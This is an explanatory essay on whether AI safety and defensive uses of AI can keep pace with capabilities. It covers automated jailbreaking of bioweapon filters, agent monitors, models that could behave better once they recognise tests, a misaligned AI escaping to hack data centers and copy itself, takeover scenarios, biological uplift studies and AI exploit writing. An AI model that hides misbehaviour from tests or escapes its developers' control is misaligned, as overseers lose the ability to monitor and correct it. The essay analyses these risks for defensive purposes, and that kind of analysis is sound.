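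AI can take over some of this work. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system to find ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of people it rewards for doing so through its bug bounty program. The company had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on October 6, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bug bounties run between April and September.

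This shows that automation can speed up safety research, at least when success is easy to check. An attempt to get around a filter either works or doesn't, so an AI can make thousands of attempts and learn from the results. Nobody has an equally clear test of whether a model's aims are good. Automation may therefore help most with the parts of safety that are easiest to measure, without weakening the first premise.

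Using AI to check AI also raises a problem of trust. The Next Web reports that Anthropic asked its model Mythos 5 to review the August risk report and gave it access to internal documents, chat channels and code. An AI reviewer can read far more than a person can, but if models from one company share a hidden flaw, the reviewer may have it too.

### Whether misbehavior is falling

The most direct evidence that alignment is keeping up would be newer models misbehaving less than older ones. Falling rates of misbehavior in tests would be some evidence of this, since developers can only fix the problems they find. But the models would have to be unable to tell that they were being tested, because otherwise they could appear to behave better when they had only become better at recognizing tests.

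In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low." The Next Web reports that the company attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, but said its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. The change therefore shows that the company has become less certain, but it is only weak evidence that the models have become worse.

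METR also reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR criticizes the report's methods but agrees that the risk is low.

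Data from real use would be more informative than tests, because models have less reason to think that someone is evaluating them. Anthropic has begun to publish some. IT之家 reports that in August, a system that checks the actions of Anthropic's agents in advance blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. Another system examines what the agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review around 50.

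These figures can't show a trend until Anthropic publishes them for more than one month, and even then they will be hard to interpret. The number of blocked actions could rise because the agents behave worse or because the monitor gets better at catching them. The number also leaves out whatever the monitor misses. AISI has warned British policymakers that the monitoring of AI models is advancing too slowly compared with the models, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

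### Getting everyone to adopt a safety method

A dangerous new capability creates risk even if only one developer has it, but a new safety method reduces that risk only in the models whose developers use it. Anthropic accepts this in its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), where solving the technical problems of AI safety is only one of five goals and another is making safety "a universal practice backstopped by law."

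Alignment methods that also make AI more useful can spread without a law requiring them. Developers train chatbots with human feedback because people prefer the results, so they get the safety benefit with little extra effort. But competitors have a reason not to adopt a method with a high alignment tax. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported in December 2025 that the best companies in an index of safety practices were widening their lead over the others. A race to the top should narrow that lead. The other companies may need more time to adopt the leaders' practices, but there is little sign so far that they are doing so.

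Companies have also weakened their promises to stop. Krishan reports that Anthropic will now consider a pause only if its competitors do the same, OpenAI has added similar conditions, and Google DeepMind and Meta have dropped their promises.

Even universal adoption wouldn't be enough if some developers want to do harm. Guest and colleagues call this the bad principal problem, where the principal is whoever the AI is aligned with. An AI that reliably does what its principal intends would help a government that wants to watch its entire population. Misaligned AI also endangers the people who deploy it, which may deter some of them, and better alignment removes that deterrent. The remedy for malicious developers is to keep them from obtaining powerful AI or to limit the harm they can do with it.

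### What would end the lag

The lag could last a long time because more capable models don't automatically weaken any of the four premises. They may strengthen the first, if better models are also better at recognizing tests. Anthropic argues that effective safety research requires close contact with frontier systems, which means some of the work can't start until the capability exists. But once researchers have dangerous AI, they will know more about what it looks like and will have better AI to help them.

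The premise about measurement matters most. If developers could reliably tell a safe model from one that only appears safe, they could train for safety as they now train for capability, automate much more of the research, and quickly recheck each new generation of models. Customers, insurers and regulators could demand proof of safety, so companies would have a financial reason to provide it. Without a reliable test, a law meant to make AI safe can only require developers to follow certain procedures.

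If an alignment method stayed reliable as models became more capable, developers would not have to keep repeating the work, and slow measurement would matter less. Such a method could end the lag at a careful company. To end it worldwide, incautious developers would also have to adopt the method, either because skipping it would save them little time or money or because governments enforced it.

Developers could also delay advances in capabilities. Kaplan reports that in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits on how capable their models may become. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI. This would hold back capabilities even if all four premises were true, but somebody would have to decide when a company had reached the milestone,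 which again requires a way to measure safety.

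## Whether safe AI can defend against unsafe AI

If some developers never make their AI safe, careful ones can still use safe AI to limit the harm, an approach called defensive deployment. Karnofsky's plan in *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* depends on careful developers releasing powerful, safe AI before anyone else has a comparable system. Because people trust this AI, it spreads widely and attracts a lot of money and computing power, which its developers use to build the next generation. By the time a dangerous system appears, it has fewer security holes to exploit and has to compete with equally capable AI for money and allies.

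### Why more resources might be enough

In 2019, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this hope more precise with his strategy-stealing assumption, which says that for any strategy an unaligned AI can use to gain influence over the long-term future, people with aligned AI and similar resources have one that works about as well. The name comes from a proof that the second player can't have a winning strategy in games like tic-tac-toe, because the first player could copy it.

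Suppose a hundred groups with equal resources and the same options compete for shares of influence that always add up to 100%. One group is an unaligned AI, and the other 99 use aligned AI. If the unaligned AI had a strategy that guaranteed it more than 1% on average, whatever the others did, the other 99 could use it too. Each of the hundred would then average more than 1%, which is impossible. So the unaligned AI can't guarantee itself a larger share of influence than its share of the resources.

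Unaligned AI could still gain more than its share if others plan badly, so aligned AI has to be about as good at planning. People also have to use aligned AI well. Christiano worried that some would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because doing so seemed like a good idea at the time.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, argued in 2025 that the world can handle some bad AIs under two conditions. The vast majority of the computing power that runs AI must go to systems that faithfully obey responsible people, and society must work to tilt the offense-defense balance toward defenders. The second condition implies that a majority of computing power may not be enough. Barak thinks the order of events matters a great deal, because the world will be much safer if AI improves vaccine production before it helps anyone engineer a virus. A few large companies run many of the world's AI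 chips, which may make the first condition easier to meet, but they would need to know that their models are obedient, and they have no reliable test for that.

### When a majority isn't enough

Suppose defenders have 99 times as many resources as an attacker but have to protect a thousand cities. If they divide their resources evenly, each city gets about a tenth of what the attacker can use against a single one. This is a serious problem for defenses that people have to build in every city. It matters much less for a software patch or a vaccine formula, which costs almost nothing to copy.

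The layout of the defenses matters too. Suppose there are five, and each stops 70% of attacks. An attacker that has to get past all five succeeds about 0.24% of the time. But if each defense guards a separate route, an attacker that can try every route has an 83% chance of getting through. Adding layers to a well-guarded route does little good if another route leads to the same catastrophe.

Defenders also have to obey laws that attackers ignore. A company that wants to fix a hospital's computers needs the hospital's permission. Its AI can't take over other people's servers to run more copies of itself, or test a vaccine on people who haven't agreed. But defenders can raise money openly and ask the police and the public for help. Governments could let defensive AI do more, but an AI with permission to break into any computer would be very dangerous if it were misaligned.

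The proof behind strategy-stealing also assumes that the total amount of influence is fixed, which is false if a conflict can destroy everyone. One critic illustrated this with a game between two equally strong sides, one careful and one reckless. Either can launch an attack with a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of destroying both sides. If neither attacks, each has a 50% chance of winning. Each side values its own victory at 3 and mutual destruction at 0. The careful side values the other's victory at 2, because everyone survives, but the reckless side values it at 0.

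The reckless side expects a payoff of 1.8 from attacking and 1.5 from waiting, so it will attack if it gets the chance. If the careful side moves first, it expects 1.8 from attacking, 1.2 from waiting for the other side to attack, and 2 from surrendering. So its best move is to surrender, even though it is as strong as the reckless side.

But fairly modest defenses would change the result. If they cut the reckless attack's chance of winning from 60% to 40%, the reckless side would expect only 1.2 from attacking, so it would do better to wait. The careful side could then wait too and expect 2.5.

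### Building technology that favors defenders

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a cofounder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that people should choose to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, as long as those technologies don't concentrate power. His examples include cleaner indoor air, vaccines that many laboratories can make, and more secure software. He distrusts centralized protection because whoever controls it may become a threat.

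In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) responds to a widely read scenario in which a misaligned AI secretly infects most of humanity with engineered germs in 2030 and then kills nearly everyone. He objects that the scenario gives the attacker years of astonishing technological progress while everyone else's defenses stay about the same. If the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, he writes, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors and air filters in buildings.

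Buterin admits that a biological war with AI would still be extremely dangerous. But he thinks imperfect defenses could prevent one, because an AI that already holds a powerful position may not risk an attack that could partly fail. The risk of partial failure would be less of a deterrent to a terrorist group, or to a misaligned AI that expects its developer to replace it within months.

His argument also requires that the AI doesn't already control the world's police and armies, can't disable everyone's defenses by hacking them, and can't persuade people that they don't need any. To help people resist persuasion, he suggests giving them AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them. This AI could help even if it were somewhat weaker than the one trying to persuade them. Getting everyone to use it would be hard, but politicians, officials and programmers could start using it much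 sooner.

Karnofsky wants careful developers to stay ahead, while Buterin thinks defense becomes unrealistic when one developer gets far ahead of everyone else. Each may be right about a different danger. A long lead gives people time to prepare for what terrorists will do with a capability once it spreads. But if the leader's AI is misaligned, a long lead means nobody else has an AI strong enough to stop it.

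### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom proposed in 2019 that some technologies may be too dangerous for any ordinary defense. His vulnerable world hypothesis says that at some level of technology, civilization will almost certainly be devastated unless the world gets much better at policing individuals and making states cooperate. He imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Even if nearly everyone refrained, a few people would destroy cities, and no city could defend itself.

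A nuclear bomb requires material that is very hard to make. Even so, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Enriched uranium is at least a physical material that inspectors can control, unlike model weights.

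One remedy Bostrom considers is a "freedom tag" that everyone would wear, which would continuously upload video and sound for computers to check. Buterin replies that universal surveillance requires a single world power to run it, and that a powerful AI could take over the system and use it to attack. These are good reasons to fear the remedy, but the world could still be vulnerable. Whether it is depends on the particular technology, and people who study AI misuse worry most about engineered disease.

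### How much AI helps a biological attacker

An attacker has to know what to make, get the materials and equipment, have the practical skill to make it, and release it without getting caught. AI can most easily help with the knowledge.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps novices with eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Novices with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets with expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The 4.2 estimate is uncertain, partly because just ten people answered the question-based tests. But AI alone often did better than novices using it, which suggests that novices weren't using the models to their full potential.

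Laboratory work was much harder. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with AI as well. The novices had eight weeks, with no scientific instruction, to complete tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models' safety filters were turned off. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the three central tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group with the internet alone.

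AI still seemed to help a little. The group with AI got further at 21 of 22 stages, and an analysis of all the tasks together suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times. Both groups said YouTube was their most useful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

The result is less reassuring than it looks. Only nine people completed the central tasks, so even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The models also date from mid-2025, and newer ones are far more capable. But a real attacker would have to set up a stocked laboratory, which Hong and colleagues provided, and combine the steps into one project, which participants didn't have to do.

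Novices may also be less of a concern than people with more expertise. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Experts in related fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

Developers have started to run similar tests before releasing a model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how well the company's new model, Beam, and an existing one, Kimi K3, helped a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The test involved no laboratory work, so it couldn't show whether the plans would succeed. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

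Comparing a new model with an existing one shows how much danger releasing the new one would add, but many small increases can add up to a large one. If each of ten successive models made an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the one before, no single model would look alarming, but together they would raise the chance of success about 2.6-fold.

### What could stop an outbreak

An epidemic dies out if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Buterin guesses that better air quality could cut transmission fourfold, telling people immediately when they are infected threefold, and strengthening the immune system 1.5-fold. Together these would cut it 18-fold, enough to stop even measles.

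The combined effect depends heavily on how many people adopt the measures. For example, if clean air reaches only half the places where people infect one another, transmission falls by 37.5% instead of 75%. The table assumes that each measure reaches the same share of people or places and works independently of the others.

| Share reached | Combined cut | New infections per case, if normally 3 (like early Covid) | If normally 15 (like measles) |
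|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18-fold | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 90% | 11-fold | 0.27 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2.9-fold | 1.04 | 5.2 |

Even at half coverage, these measures would almost stop a disease like early Covid. They would need to reach nearly everyone to stop measles, and an attacker could choose or design a pathogen that spreads as easily. The figures also depend on Buterin's guesses.

Fast vaccines can't replace these measures. If 100 people have a new virus and the number doubles every three days, about a million people will have caught it after 40 days. A vaccine that takes 100 days would arrive far too late. But if clean air and isolation slow the doubling to once every 30 days, there will be only about 1,000 cases by day 100. Early detection also helps, because when cases double every three days, responding two weeks sooner means there are about 25 times fewer cases to contain.

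AI could shorten some of this work, but much of the delay comes after the design is finished. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and regulators authorized it 11 months later. Most of that time went into testing and manufacturing. Better AI could help plan trials and run factories, but volunteers would still need weeks to develop immunity, and researchers would need time to see who gets sick.

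Cleaning the air in buildings would probably take longer, since someone has to pay for and install equipment in millions of them. Buterin set his story of a successful defense in 2042, when pocket devices detect a new virus in a single breath, most buildings already have filtered air, and a pandemic that might have been five times worse than Covid disappears in two months. He says the best objection to his program came from people who think powerful AI may be only a few years away. He replied that the world may also need to slow AI down.

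### Adaptation buffers

Even if defenders can't keep a capability from spreading, they usually know about it before most attackers can use it. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts that AI could eventually help terrorists kill thousands or millions of people, but she doubts that governments can keep a fixed level of capability out of their hands forever. As the cost of reaching that level falls, governments would have to watch more people and would still miss some. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses as well as harmful ones.

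To lengthen the buffer, Toner suggests that developers delay the public release of dangerous capabilities and that researchers get better at predicting them. Open-weight models recently trailed public closed ones by about four to seven months, so defenders have roughly that long to prepare if they learn of a capability when a closed model comes out. If the developer warns them while the model is still internal, they may gain another two or three months.

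Whether that is long enough depends mostly on how much they have to build. These are rough judgments, since the times vary widely between countries.

| Defense | What takes the time | Are four to seven months enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter payment checks against voice-cloning fraud | Changing procedures and training staff | Usually |
| Fixes for software that its maker still supports | Testing and installing them | Often |
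| Masks for essential workers | Buying and distributing them | Yes, if factories have spare capacity |
| Screening of DNA orders for dangerous sequences | Getting every supplier to take part | Only if the rules already exist |
| Disease monitoring in major cities | Setting up laboratories and sampling | For a first version, perhaps |
| A tested vaccine for most of the world | Trials and manufacturing | No |
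| Clean air in most buildings | Paying for and installing equipment | No |

Months are therefore enough to defend against many kinds of fraud and some attacks on software, but probably not against an engineered pandemic. Defenders could still use the time to expand monitoring and stockpile masks. But they need to start work on clean air and vaccine factories years before AI can help an attacker, without waiting for proof that it will. Both would also save lives in natural epidemics, so the money wouldn't be wasted even if no attack came.

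Toner thought the buffer for helping novices make known germs had already begun. She cited OpenAI's safety report on Deep Research, a tool released in early 2025, in which the company described its models as "on the cusp" of giving such help. If she was right, a buffer of four to seven months has run out. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests the difficulty of laboratory work gave defenders extra time, but nobody knows how much is left, and better instructions or cheaper laboratory robots could shorten it.

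A buffer can also disappear without warning. Someone might discover a technique that makes models already on people's computers much more dangerous. Attackers could then use it as soon as defenders hear of it. If AI advances quickly enough, defenders may face several new threats at once, and Toner is pessimistic about the world's chances in that case.

She is also less hopeful about misaligned AI than about misuse. People have long experience of adapting to criminals with better tools, but none of facing machines smarter than themselves. Defenders can't use a buffer to prepare for a kind of attack that only the AI has devised. To anticipate it, they would need aligned AI of similar ability, which might share the attacker's hidden flaws. Air filters and stockpiled masks don't have this weakness, because they work regardless of the AI's goals.

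## Whether AI favors cyberattack or cyberdefense

Defenders have a better chance of keeping up in software than in biology, because users can often install a fix within weeks. A careful developer needs good computer security, because it will lose its lead if someone steals its model's weights. Hacking is also one of the main ways for a malicious person or a misaligned AI to get money, computers and leverage over other people. Cybercrime costs the world hundreds of billions of dollars a year, according to *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security. The NotPetya malware alone did more than $10 billion in damage in 2017. An AI that escaped its developer's control could steal money to rent computers, or break into data centers and run copies of itself there.

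Much of the debate concerns vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone use a program in ways its maker never intended. An attacker writes an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. The maker writes a patch, which users then have to install. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that AI that is good at finding flaws can help both sides. The effect on security therefore depends on which side gains more.

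*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that asking which side is ahead probably isn't very useful, because the goal is to push the balance toward defense either way. That is reasonable advice for a government deciding what research to fund, but a developer's decision about how widely to release a powerful new model does depend on the balance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends spreading a technology widely if it favors defense and restricting it if it favors attack and could cause a catastrophe.

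### How the advantage could change sides

In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the growing investment can favor attack at first and defense later. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) discusses their work.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws, and each side independently has a probability *p* of finding any one of them. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has missed it, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*). The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is therefore

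1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))^10

If nobody installs the patches, the defender's discoveries make no difference, and the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker can get into an updated computer | Attacker can get into a computer that nobody updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| 10% | 61% | 65% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 61% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 9.5% | over 99.9% |

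More searching helps the attacker at first, because two sides that have each searched only a little mostly find different flaws. Once both search thoroughly, the defender has already fixed nearly everything the attacker finds. But those fixes protect only people who install them, so on a computer that nobody updates, better tools for finding flaws help only the attacker.

The model also assumes that no new flaws appear, but programmers add them whenever they change a program. It further assumes that defenders invest in security, which *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* identifies as the weak point for many ordinary companies. The pattern may not hold outside software. Pilz and colleagues note that Garfinkel and Dafoe found large differences between military technologies, with missiles, for example, likely to favor the attacker.

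### Why attackers might gain more

Withers thinks AI has helped defenders more than attackers so far, because defenders can use it to watch large networks and respond quickly, but gives three reasons this could change.

The cost of running the best models can favor attackers. Suppose a company's software has 2,000 parts, a tenth of which contain a serious flaw, and a thorough search costs $1,000 per part. Checking every part would cost the company $2 million, and it would have to pay again when a better model came out. An attacker could check 20 parts for $20,000 and have an 88% chance of finding a serious flaw.

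This problem is much smaller for software that many companies share. If 10,000 companies use the same program and split the cost of checking it, each pays $200. Companies that use Apple's devices or Google's servers already benefit from those firms' spending on security. But *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that many companies also run their own software, which nobody else will pay to check.

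Withers also expects AI to remove a bottleneck that has limited attackers. A sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of work, which may be one reason cyberattacks played only a modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. An AI that could carry out a whole attack alone would let a government launch many attacks at short notice.

The third reason is that AI's mistakes hurt defenders more than attackers. If a hospital's AI wrongly decides that a computer is under attack and shuts it down, it may harm patients. An attacker whose AI makes a mistake usually loses only one attempt. This seems likely to remain a problem as long as models are unreliable. It matters less when defenders use AI to search for flaws, since people can check what it finds before they change anything.

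### Project Glasswing's head start

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest test so far of letting defenders use a dangerous capability first. In early April 2026, the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public but gave access to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update Anthropic published on May 22, reports that these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

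Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can read the code of such projects, and volunteers maintain many of them.

| Open-source flaws, as of May 22, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws of any severity | 23,019 |
| Suspected flaws that Mythos Preview rated as serious | 6,202 |
| Those that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Those that turned out to be real | 1,587 |
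| Those that turned out to be real and serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported serious flaws with a patch | 75 |

The slow part was the human work of confirming each flaw, explaining it to the maintainers, and writing a patch. False alarms were a smaller problem, since about 91% of the flaws that people checked were real. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Others asked for reports before anyone had checked them, and Anthropic reported 175 of the 530 flaws this way.

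Anthropic says that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. If it had reported the 530 flaws at a steady rate over seven weeks, and maintainers had patched each in exactly two weeks, about 380 would have had patches by May 22. Only 75 did. Anthropic may have made most of its reports recently, and it thinks its count missed some patches. The average may also leave out flaws that were still unpatched, in which case the typical wait is longer than two weeks.

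Whether a head start is long enough depends on how quickly defenders can work through such a backlog. On May 22, Anthropic had another 827 confirmed serious flaws that it hadn't yet reported. It expected nearly 3,900 of all the suspected flaws to be serious, or about 3,370 after subtracting the 530. The update doesn't give a date for the first report, so the table compares two assumptions.

| Backlog | If the 530 reports took 7 weeks (76 a week) | If they took 14 weeks (38 a week) |
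|---|---|---|
| 827 confirmed flaws | 11 weeks | 22 weeks |
| About 3,370 expected flaws | 10 months | 20 months |

With a lead of about six months, Anthropic could therefore report all the confirmed flaws in time, but only 30 to 60% of the expected ones. To report all the expected flaws, it would have to handle about 130 a week, 1.7 times the faster rate, which seems achievable with more staff. But maintainers would still have to write the patches, and users would have to install them. Anthropic also planned to keep searching, which would add to the backlog.

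The head start lasted less than six months, at least for writing exploits. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026), Anthropic expected many competitors to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai announced the open-weight GLM-5.3 in August, and in late September Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with such capabilities "have now arrived." Epoch AI, which measures hacking ability more broadly, puts open-weight models 6 to 7 months behind.

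Glasswing still left defenders better off than an immediate public release would have, because attackers would have had the same model from the first day. Its main weakness was its limited reach. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. But it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools. Most would have to rely on Glasswing's partners to fix the software they all use.

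### When a patch tells attackers where to look

A patch can also help attackers, because it shows them which part of a program was faulty. Someone who works out the flaw from the patch can attack anyone who hasn't installed it yet. Working out the flaw used to take a skilled person a lot of time, so few attackers could do it before users updated.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, produced working exploits for all six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26. The model used only information that was public when each version came out, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Each exploit could steal a file from a person who did nothing except visit a web page. Computing cost about $1,000 per version, and the fastest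 success took 12 hours.

An ordinary criminal might not get these results so cheaply. Epoch spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including experiments and preparation. The attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a second, previously unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. A similar effort against Google's Chrome browser also cost around $100,000 and failed. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models will help attackers or defenders more overall.

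Their results do show how fast defenders have to be. Firefox and Chrome both release updates weekly. If a fix becomes public at a random time during the week and reaches every user in the next update, attackers who need two days to write an exploit will finish before the update about 71% of the time. With daily updates, an exploit that took two days to write would always come too late, but one that took 12 hours would be ready in time for half of the fixes. Real users are exposed for longer, since many don't install updates immediately.

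Ament and colleagues therefore suggest that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to release them. This is harder for open-source projects, which normally do their work in public. It also gives less protection than it used to, because AI is getting better at reconstructing readable code from compiled programs. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can identify flaws from Windows updates, even though Microsoft keeps the source code secret.

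### The UK's hardest simulated network

Besides finding a flaw, an attacker usually has to move through a network to reach something valuable. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then spent five months building a much harder simulation, called Zero Energy, with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Unlike earlier simulations, Zero Energy had no deliberate weakness for models to find.

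The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy cyber test in every completed run, with no human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, with a median cost of $168 and time of 15.4 hours, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. Twelve successes in a row don't rule out a 20% failure rate, but that rate would matter little to an attacker who can try again for $168.

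The two successful models formed and tested their own hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had never seen a model do in its simulations. AISI says the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI gives a model that rating if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. A model also qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems.

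Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains the test's limits. AISI turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the public couldn't get the same help from the released version. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, as if someone had already broken in, though the models still had no passwords. The network had automatic security controls but no staff to notice and respond to an attack. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search.

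The lack of defenders is the test's most important limitation for judging the offense-defense balance. The test measured only what an AI attacker spends when nobody uses AI to stop it. Many organizations today may be in that position, but the test doesn't show what would happen if the company spent even a few hundred dollars on an AI defender about as capable as the attacker.

### What has happened outside tests

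Defenders have sped up. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Microsoft fixed 198 flaws in its monthly release in June (*Patch Tuesday June 2026*, Bicer, 2026) and 570 in July (*Patch Tuesday July 2026*, Bicer, 2026). Companies that used Anthropic's security tool on their own code patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. They could fix the code themselves, whereas Anthropic had to wait for volunteers to fix open-source projects.

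AI can also find mistakes in how people set up their systems. In a two-week exercise, AISI used several models to search a test version of its own research platform. The models helped its staff find and fix several problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

An unusually large release of patches may mean that the software has become safer, or that it contained far more flaws than anyone knew. Microsoft's customers had almost three times as many flaws to deal with in July as in June, and each patch protects only the customers who install it.

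*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that, by late September, there had been no rise in cyberattacks comparable to the rise in patches. It quotes Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, who expected AI-enabled attacks to grow because attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can.

Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says the agency partly blamed cheap, capable open models. The rise came soon after the release of GLM-5.3, but the article doesn't show that this model caused it. All the attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, and the AI's tools gave attackers nothing a typical criminal couldn't already get. Basic weaknesses such as exposed passwords were also enough in most cases where companies' models broke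 into real systems during tests.

So far, AI seems to have done more to make ordinary attacks cheaper and faster than to make new kinds of attack common. Organizations can stop many ordinary attacks with known measures, such as installing patches and requiring a second proof of identity at login, but many still haven't taken these measures, which have been available for years.

### The transition and the long run

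Attackers could have the advantage for some years even if defenders eventually win. Anthropic describes the present as an interim period in which AI finds flaws quickly while people patch them slowly, and hopes that it will end with "a permanent advantage for defenders." Simple arithmetic shows what that would take. When the rates are steady,

known flaws still open to attack = flaws discovered per week × weeks until users install the fix

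If people discover 100 flaws a week and users take ten weeks to install each fix, 1,000 known flaws are open to attack at any time. If AI raises discoveries to 500 a week and users don't update faster, the number rises to 5,000. Once AI has found most of the old flaws, discoveries might fall back to 100 a week, mostly new flaws that programmers keep adding, and the number would return to 1,000. To lower it further, developers would have to catch flaws before release and users would have to update sooner. If developers caught 90% of new flaws before release and users updated within two weeks, only 20 would be open at once.

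A stronger model may find flaws that earlier models missed, which would start the transition again. Mozilla had already searched Firefox with Opus 4.6 when Mythos Preview found many more flaws in it. Months later, the browser still had the unpublished flaw that Epoch's attacks relied on. Some of these flaws may be in newer code, but it doesn't look as if anyone has come close to finding them all.

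Formal verification offers a way out of this cycle for some programs. It proves mathematically that code has a certain property, such as never using memory it shouldn't, for every input the proof covers. If the proof is sound, even a stronger model can't find a violation for those inputs, because there isn't one. Such proofs used to be too expensive for most software. The proof for seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

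AI could make such proofs much easier to produce by writing them. A small program can check each proof step by step, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. Defenders could therefore get some reliable protection from an AI whose aims they weren't sure about, whereas an ordinary patch written by that AI might hide a new flaw.

People still have to check that a proof covers the right property, and it may cover less than they assume, such as only inputs up to a certain size. A program can also use a safe library in an unsafe way, or run on a faulty chip. Proofs about code also can't stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller. The NCSC's recent cases all involved familiar weaknesses, so proofs would have to spread alongside better everyday security to reduce attacks much.

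### What would show a lasting shift to defense

A good test of whether software is running out of serious flaws would be to have each new model search the same code after developers had fixed everything the previous model found. If several generations of stronger models found fewer and fewer serious flaws for the same effort, the flaws would be running out. Apart from these fixes, the code has to stay the same, because otherwise nobody can distinguish old flaws that earlier models missed from new ones.

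For each important security fix, researchers could also record how long an open-weight model takes to write an exploit for the flaw and what share of users have updated by then. Defense is gaining if that share rises even as models get faster. An average could be misleading, though, because a few million computers that haven't been updated may be enough for an attacker who wants to steal money or run copies of an AI.

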